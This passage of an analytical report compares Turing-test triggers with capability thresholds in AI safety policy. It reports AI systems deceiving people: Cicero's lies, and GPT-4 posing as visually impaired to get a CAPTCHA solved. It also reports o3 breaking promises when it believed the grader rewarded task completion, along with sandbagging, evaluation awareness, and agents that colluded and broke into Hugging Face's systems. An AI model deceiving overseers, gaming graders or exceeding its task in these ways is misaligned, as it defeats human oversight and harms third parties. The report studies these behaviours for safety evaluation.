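"Double the rate" is easy to misread because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together equal a 9-fold increase in compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

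The same example shows that doubling researchers' output has a different effect, because more productive researchers can improve algorithms faster but don't increase the supply of chips. The table below holds compute growth fixed in all but the last row.

| Case | Compute growth in a year | Gain from algorithms | Combined | Rate against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
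| Algorithmic progress doubles | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress triples | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| Both double | 9× | 9× | 81× | 2 |

So even if doubling research output doubled algorithmic progress, the overall rate of progress would rise by only half. The gain would probably be smaller, since researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first and many experiments have to wait for computing time. Anthropic notes that doubling inputs doesn't necessarily double progress. An earlier version of its policy could have referred to either researchers' productivity or progress in capabilities, and Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April to make clear that it meant progress in capabilities.

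### The parts that stay slow

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how much the unautomated parts of a job hold back the whole. Let p be the share of the work, measured by the time it used to take, that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes it. Work that took one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the untouched part and p/s for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

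If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, the whole job goes about 8.5 times faster, but if it does only half of the work at that speed, the job goes about twice as fast.

| Share of work sped up | 4 times faster | 50 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 34 | 100 |

If half the work stays slow, making the other half instant is barely better than making it 50 times faster. Almost all further gains then have to come from speeding up a larger share of the work. The work left to people seems to be mostly making decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the AI made most of those about how to do it. Probably few of these users were AI researchers, so a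 research team may divide the work differently.

The formula also clarifies a dispute over how much productivity would have to rise to double progress. The Decoder reports that in an internal survey in March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that the company's model Mythos Preview had raised their output 4-fold. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and estimated elsewhere that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, arguing that if "uplift" means that everyone works that many times faster, a 40-fold uplift should produce far more than a doubling.

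The formula implies that a 40-fold uplift only doubles the pace if nearly half of what determines progress doesn't speed up at all. That is possible if waiting for computing time is a large part of the job. It is less plausible if researchers respond by planning their experiments better, as people usually do when one resource becomes plentiful and another stays scarce. The formula leaves out such adjustments because it assumes a fixed mix of work, so it is more useful as a warning against reading a productivity figure as a rate of progress than as a forecast.

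### Discovery without a humanlike discoverer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, has advanced research, though it doesn't resemble a researcher. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores versions of it. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the models build on the best versions in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

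AlphaEvolve sped up AI development directly by making a central piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, a saving of that size is expected if that piece of code took up about 5% of the training time. The saving was small, but a system with no conversational abilities of its own had helped to train its successors.

(The language models inside AlphaEvolve are another matter. Given a persona, one of them might do well in a Turing test. A regulator who relied on imitation would have to decide whether to test the whole system or its parts, and would get different answers.)

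AlphaEvolve needs a scoring program before it can start, so it works only on checkable tasks, where AI is already strongest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports more work of this kind, including a computer-verifiable formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. Much of AI research is checkable too, but deciding which question deserves a month of a company's computing power is not, and people still make that decision for AlphaEvolve. These examples show that AI can do some of the work extremely well, but they don't establish how large p is.

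### Measured effects on output

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, even though code is the easiest output to count. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in lines of code but called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

It is more useful to ask how fast AI research itself is moving. The best public evidence also concerns Anthropic, and the company and its outside assessors interpret it differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company added that its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements because the models had reached the top of the scale.

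METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question, using internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

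The result depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of handling the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Because progress compounds, small differences in the rate produce large differences in growth. If the index tracked the quantity in Anthropic's 9-fold example, which is far from certain, a rate of 1.4 would mean 22-fold growth in a year and 1.9 would mean 65-fold.

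Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

Whether Anthropic has met its own threshold is therefore open to argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic nonetheless decided in November that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate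 from a few days before. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't prove a doubling, so Anthropic's decision is defensible. A claim that the company is nowhere near a doubling would be much harder to defend, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

### The undetected colleague

In the version of an imitation test that best fits research, an AI system would join a research team remotely under a human name. It would pass if none of its colleagues suspected anything after several months. It would have to choose questions, defend its plans in meetings and recover from failed experiments. A pass would be strong evidence that it could do nearly all of a researcher's job, and so that Anthropic's first condition, the replacement of its research staff, was close to being met.

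But a dangerous speed-up can come well before that. If AI does its tasks 50 times faster, the pace of research doubles once AI takes over about half of the work, even if people still do the other half. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In METR's estimate from the autumn, Anthropic was already improving its models at about twice the old rate while still employing human researchers.

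The test would also mark a system down for the speed and scale that make it dangerous. A system that finishes a month's work in an hour, works through the night and handles forty projects at once would not pass for a human colleague. To stay undetected, it would have to hold back its results and submit them at a human pace, and it would then hardly accelerate research at all.

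## Deception

Deception is the hardest case for the argument, because passing for human is itself a way of deceiving people. An AI system working undercover as a colleague would have to lie every day about what it was. In their preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) call the test "an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people", and Jones has also described it as "a game about lying".

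A defender of the imitation trigger can go further and argue that regulators should treat a pass as a warning, because the imitation test measures the one ability that could spoil every other safety test. To fool a suspicious judge, a machine has to keep a false story consistent, predict what the judge will believe and hide what it knows. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt told the models that they had no expansive knowledge of the world, so a very capable model passes partly by seeming less capable than it is. If a model did the same in a test of weapons knowledge, evaluators would miss the danger.

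This is partly right, but how much of it is right depends on whom the system deceives and about what. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. They deliberately don't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own, since a pattern of misleading behavior can do the same harm either way. But their definition covers at least three things that carry different risks.

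| | False belief | Who holds it | Who chose the deceit | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing an assigned human role | The system is a person | A judge or customer | The operator | Turing tests |
| Misleading others to reach a goal | Something about the system's plans, or about the facts | An opponent, user or bystander | Often nobody: someone set the goal, and deceit turned out to help | Games and scenarios in which lying pays |
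| Misleading developers | The system lacks an ability that it has, or has aims that it lacks | The people who build, test and oversee it | Nobody outside the system | Changing what the system believes about its rewards, or examining its internal workings |

### A role that the experimenters wrote

In the Turing test study, much of the deception came from the experimenters. Jones and Bergen told the models to pass for human. They had also tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combination that worked best. Their software gave each model a name, a city and a set of languages, and delayed every message to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type.

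The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and the people running the models knew what the models were doing. The experimenters had also instructed the models to feign ignorance, and the models would not do so in a weapons test unless someone gave them a similar instruction.

Passing the test therefore demonstrates obedience as much as deceit. A model that passes can keep up a false identity when its operator wants it to, which is a real danger to the people it talks to. (The section on matching the trigger to the duty covers fraud and disclosure.) But passing provides little evidence about whether the model would mislead the operator.

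### Cicero

The best-known system to mislead people in pursuit of a goal is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once. Agreements aren't binding, so players have to win trust and sometimes profit from breaking it.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, a system with two main parts. A planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. A fairly small language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much of it away.

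Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Nobody told the opponents they were playing an AI. No message during play suggested that anyone had noticed, and only one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park and colleagues found many exceptions in the game records. In one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea, then promised to help England defend it. In another, after a ten-minute outage, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

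Some of Cicero's deceit came from the parts that Meta had designed to keep it honest and competitive. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop the system. When Cicero planned to betray someone, the language model produced honest messages, but a filter rejected them because they would have warned the victim, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn it would often apologize for not having seen the other player's message in time, and the victims often forgave it. Nobody at Meta had chosen this lie, which Cicero presumably told because people in the training data say the same thing after a silence.

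Cicero is a weaker example for the defender than it looks. It both passed for human and deceived people, but the two had less to do with each other, and with its success, than the league results suggest. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 more games in which the players knew a computer was taking part and had to guess which players it controlled. Their score, which combined how many bots they caught with how often their accusations were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know to look. This is a little generous to the players, because Cicero typically held about four of the six other seats, so anyone who accused everybody would also have scored about 0.8.

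The human players knew about the bots, but Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, when it would have been expected to win about 14 based on its share of the seats alone. It also finished with more territory on average than human players did with each of the seven countries.

Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing AI, won mostly through tactics, not by lying better than people. By an automatic count, it broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. The count is rough because only about half of the flagged cases were genuine and the method can't detect deceptive silences or false excuses. Cicero was also less persuasive than human players, succeeding 10.9% of the time when it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, compared with 21.1% for humans. In games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a player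 only 0.2 scoring territories, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

An imitation trigger would have fired for Cicero, at least among unsuspecting players, even though Cicero could only play Diplomacy. It would not have fired for two other systems that Park and colleagues describe, which created false beliefs without holding a conversation. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding, and AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, feinted by sending troops toward places it was not going to attack.

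Sometimes, though, a system reaches its goal by passing for human. Park and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It got a person to solve the puzzle by pretending to be someone with impaired vision. The person might have refused if they had known they were dealing with a machine. Human likeness does add to the danger here, as it does with the identity checks that stand in the way of autonomous replication. But sending one plausible message to someone who isn't comparing two witnesses is much easier than passing a Turing test, so a system could deceive people this way well before it met the trigger.

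### Do humanlike models lie more?

If skill at passing were a good sign of deceit in general, we might expect the most humanlike models to be the least honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measured how often models lie under pressure, and it included three of the models from Jones and Bergen's study. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separate, neutral questions establish what the model believes. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie only when it contradicts that belief, so honest mistakes don't count.

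GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, GPT-4.5 in 43.5% and Llama 3.1 405B in 28.0%. In the Turing test with the basic prompt, Llama had the highest win rate and GPT-4o the lowest. Three models are far too few to establish that humanlike models lie less, and with the persona prompt GPT-4.5 did much better than Llama. Still, these results show no sign that more humanlike models lie more, which a defender of the indistinguishability trigger would need to show.

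The lying rates need careful interpretation because in some scenarios, such as writing disinformation, the user has in effect chosen the lie, and the model is again partly obeying. The benchmark also tests for lies about facts in the world, not about the model's own abilities or aims. Its most useful result for safety triggers may be that models trained with more computing power knew more facts but did not lie less.

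### Misleading developers

Developers know their model is a machine, so it can't mislead them by passing for human, but they could be wrong about why it behaves well. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often decides which outputs earn a reward. One model might learn to do what its developers want, and another to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave the same way.

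*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure whether a model is seeking reward. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize that it was being tested. They then gave both copies the same task and compared the results.

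In the main honesty experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, with about 300 attempts in each condition.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when it believes the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
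|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The broken promises misled the supervisor about a tool, but the kept promises could mislead developers about the model's values, which are more important. The late version kept its word 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and anyone who saw only those attempts would reasonably have concluded that it valued honesty. The results in the other column suggest that its honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well.

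The gap also widened in a second scenario, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The change seems specific to the grader. When the researchers set the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other on coding style, the gaps changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but did badly with the model trained to please users.

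These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product customers used. Most of the tests were coding tasks, and the effect was weaker in some of them. The tests show that ordinary capability training can make a model's honesty depend on its grader, but they don't measure how common this is in released models.

Nothing in the task required the model to seem human. Park and colleagues mention a much simpler case, in which AI agents misled their overseers without any conversation. The agents learned to play dead during a safety test meant to eliminate the fastest-replicating variants.

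### A second kind of indistinguishability

Højmark and colleagues say that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can be "behaviorally indistinguishable" during training. The same term is used for a machine that judges can't tell from a person, but here the comparison is between a model that behaves well generally and one that behaves well only when somebody is testing it. A model could be indistinguishable in one sense but not the other.

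Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let H be all the possible interactions with a model, and let H_E be the finite set of interactions that a test E covers. Suppose that two models respond identically throughout H_E but differently elsewhere in H. Then for every possible set of test results D,

P₁(D) = P₂(D),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the first and second model produce those results. No way of scoring D can tell the models apart, and repeating the same test doesn't help.

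Put this way, the theorem is close to a truism, because every finite test leaves something out. That gap becomes a serious problem when a model can pick up cues about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without falling into lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always mark the safe route. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 0.008%. In new layouts with half the guardrails missing, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

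The size of the possible difference depends on how much the model can learn about its situation. Let I be the information that its input carries about whether it is in a test or in real use, assuming that each is equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I).

If the input carries no information about which setting the model is in, I is zero and the model must behave the same in both. But even a little information can allow a large difference. I is measured in nats, and answering a yes-or-no question with even odds takes about 0.69 nats. An input that carries 0.02 nats, or 3% of that, allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points. This is only an upper limit, since a model may detect that it is in a test and behave no differently.

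Current models can often distinguish evaluations from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rank a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

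There is some evidence that models act on their awareness of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing this awareness reliably increased a model's misbehavior. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The same paper attributes some apparent misalignment to models' eagerness to please researchers, and Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it recognizes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A trigger based on such behavior could therefore produce false alarms as well as misses.

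### Why capability tests don't escape

The problem affects every trigger that relies only on behavior, including the tests for dangerous capabilities that proponents of this argument prefer to imitation tests. A model that recognizes a capability test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also exploit the test situation to cheat and appear more capable than it is.

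Deception doesn't make every test result equally unreliable, however. If a model produces a working exploit under conditions that rule out cheating, it can write exploits, whatever its motives. Only a poor result on a capability test is ambiguous, because the model may have held back. In tests of honesty or obedience, a good result is ambiguous, since a model that behaves well just to pass would also produce it. A trigger based on observed misbehavior can therefore miss a model that behaves well only under observation.

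A model can deliberately fail an imitation test, just as it can a capability test. If it didn't want to set off the trigger, it could admit to being an AI. The main strength of a capability test is that success is reliable evidence of the ability being tested, but success on an imitation test would show only that the model can pass for human. The result also wouldn't help evaluators distinguish a well-aligned model from a reward-seeking one, since both could imitate humans equally well.

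### Evidence from inside the model

If behavior in tests isn't enough, evaluators need other evidence. The easiest to obtain is the reasoning that many models write before answering. The early and late versions of o3 explicitly discussed their graders in 30% to 32% of attempts at the tests for reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues consider such reasoning an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its actions.

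Researchers can also look for signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also changed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed, which is better evidence that the representation affects behavior than a correlation would be.

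The experiment with invented documents still measures behavior, but it changes the model's beliefs first, so it shows how the model would act if it thought something else would be rewarded. It also compares versions of the model from one training run to find when the problem developed, which no test of the finished model could do.

None of this evidence can yet prove that a model is aligned. Santos-Grueiro points out that nobody has established how to tell whether an internal feature reflects robust alignment or a superficial rule that works in tests. These methods also need access to a model's weights, internal computations or training history. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to the finished model can't use them, so a trigger based on this evidence would depend on the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

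### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 requires that human likeness and danger often occur without each other, or do so in the cases that matter most. The defender is right that they always occur together in impersonation, because the harm consists of people taking a machine for a person. An imitation test is a sensible way to detect the ability to impersonate.

Whether a system seems human is partly relevant to the risk that it will mislead others to reach a goal. A system can bluff and feint without seeming human, and Cicero, an AI that plays the game Diplomacy, won against people who knew it was playing. But many victims are more willing to help, pay or trust a person than a machine, and a deceptive system is more dangerous to them if it seems convincingly human. A regulator could reasonably treat passing an indistinguishability test as one warning sign among several, provided that failing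 the test never counted as evidence of safety.

The premise is strongest for deceiving developers, the form of deception that matters most for alignment risk because it could hide every other danger. Deceiving developers depends on recognizing a test and working out what the grader wants, and small talk with a stranger requires little of either ability. The evidence is still indirect because nobody gave the two versions of o3 an imitation test. The late version may have become better at passing for human as well as more sensitive to its grader. Even if it did, OpenAI would have learned nothing about the promises from seeing it pass.

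## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company safety policies

The argument's fourth premise, that better triggers than human likeness exist, rests mostly on the safety policies that AI companies have published since 2023. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards. A threshold can fail if a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. By late 2026, companies had applied, rewritten and argued over thresholds enough to expose several other problems.

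### From a route to harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a way people could suffer severe harm and works back to something it can test. The threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clear example. That version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

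1. The route to harm is that people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
2. A model would contribute if it could get them through the steps at which they would otherwise fail.
3. Anthropic sets the threshold at *significant* help with weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that only repeats what any textbook contains should fall below it.
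4. Evaluators test models before they reach that level, so the tests have to show when a model is getting close.
5. Past the threshold, Anthropic maintains classifiers (separate models that watch for dangerous exchanges and block them), exempts only trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights against theft.

The fourth step has been hard to make precise. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a safety margin of a 6-fold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still that far short of the threshold. The company tested again after every 4-fold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering a warning would still be short of the threshold at its next test.

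This scheme requires knowing how much ability a given increase in compute will bring. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support it. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6-fold margin, and that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The current policy doesn't specify the deciding tests in advance. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, and lets them choose the evidence.

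### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and the last column of the table follows its September 2025 version.

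| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training use known weapons; separately, stands in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or does the whole job unaided | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add severe harm |
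| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives attackers enough help to add severe harm |
| AI research | Could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: worth a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: outdoes human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can automate any research team's work |
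| Misaligned systems | People rely on the system heavily, and it has wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | Not a tracked category | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, to undermine human control |
| Main response | Company plans and published Risk Reports, with stricter measures as recommendations to the industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Security measures, and a review of the safety argument before release |

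None of these thresholds depends on whether a system seems human. The closest is harmful manipulation, for which Google DeepMind has a threshold and OpenAI's newer framework has risk tiers. But a machine can change people's minds even when they know it is a machine, so harmful manipulation doesn't require passing for human.

The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, so hacking ability that triggers OpenAI's strictest duties would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic also used to treat autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it concluded that the abilities it had first specified didn't warrant the stricter standard, or, in this report's terms, that the trigger would raise false alarms. It made replication a checkpoint instead, which prompted further testing and faster preparation.

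Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is unusual because capability alone isn't enough to meet it. The system must be moderately capable of autonomous action and subterfuge, but people must also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's main example is a system used widely inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model would not meet the threshold if it were only answering visitors' questions on a museum's website.

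This is an improvement on a pure capability threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between what a system can do and what people let it do applies here, and a developer can measure the second part by checking its agents' permissions. The required response is weak, because Anthropic's own duty at this threshold is to describe in its Risk Reports the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's own model, but it is hard to give that review much weight on this question.

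### Astra, August to September 2026

The clearest test of a capability threshold so far is OpenAI's handling of Astra. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to only the night before.

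Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

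On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face the month before. A later post describes the two-week pause as following the break-in, so it is unclear how much OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

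OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser-component flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor. Outside the benchmarks, it combined several flaws it had found in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release but at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

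OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the day its president welcomed the "AGI era". His statement triggered none of the duties described so far, because the framework has no AGI threshold, the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract had ended in April, and OpenAI had already strengthened Astra's safeguards. A trigger based on passing for human would not have created a new duty in August either. GPT-4.5 had passed the standard Turing test more than a year earlier, so a duty that began with the first pass would already have applied to models that could do far less damage.

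The threshold worked less well at providing lead time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, which was evidently enough time to build the safeguards it wanted for customers. But the company also needed safeguards during development, and by August 7 it had already trained a model that might be Critical and was using it internally.

The framework also leaves OpenAI to decide when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI relies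 on classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest, and it may be right to, but the framework doesn't specify whether a refusal rate of 80%, 91.5% or 99% is high enough for release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had asked them to carry out. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

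OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, so a model below the Critical threshold caused the most alarming incident of the summer. This looks like a failure of the threshold, but that depends on which models took part, and OpenAI's three posts about Astra don't name them. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before Astra, is the obvious candidate. OpenAI later built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Sol was among the agents in July.

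If it was, the model had already met the threshold, because OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity. But the duties at that level mainly concern release, and the break-in happened during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned its production safeguards off as part of the testing procedure. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Its monitoring had also focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The problem was therefore probably that the duties attached to the threshold were too narrow.

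A drawback of capability thresholds is that testing for dangerous capabilities is itself dangerous, and becomes more so as models improve. To learn whether a model can hack, for example, evaluators have to let it try, without the safeguards that would hide its full ability. An imitation test doesn't have this drawback, because the model only makes small talk with a judge for five minutes. Estimating training compute is safer still. The remedy is to contain the tests better, and OpenAI has since required stronger isolation for code written by models and tighter limits on internet access. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safeguards for research and internal use as well as for release.

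The decoy tests point to a second gap, in what the thresholds measure. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, though it is a much better hacker than Sol. A threshold based purely on ability would rank Astra as more dangerous, even though Sol showed more of the propensity that mattered in July. OpenAI had trained Astra with the incident in mind, and a capable model might recognize a decoy, so Astra's zero is weaker evidence of good behavior than Sol's 56% is of bad behavior. Still, the result supports having a separate trigger for observed misbehavior, so that an incident can create obligations whatever the model's capability rating. OpenAI in effect treated the break-in as such a trigger. Immediately afterwards, and weeks before the warning about Astra, it paused research work in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access.

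OpenAI would not have learned from the indistinguishability trigger that the network around a hacking test needed attention. A defender could still say that the trigger would have applied to these agents, since models had been passing Turing tests for over a year.

### Thresholds defined by human jobs

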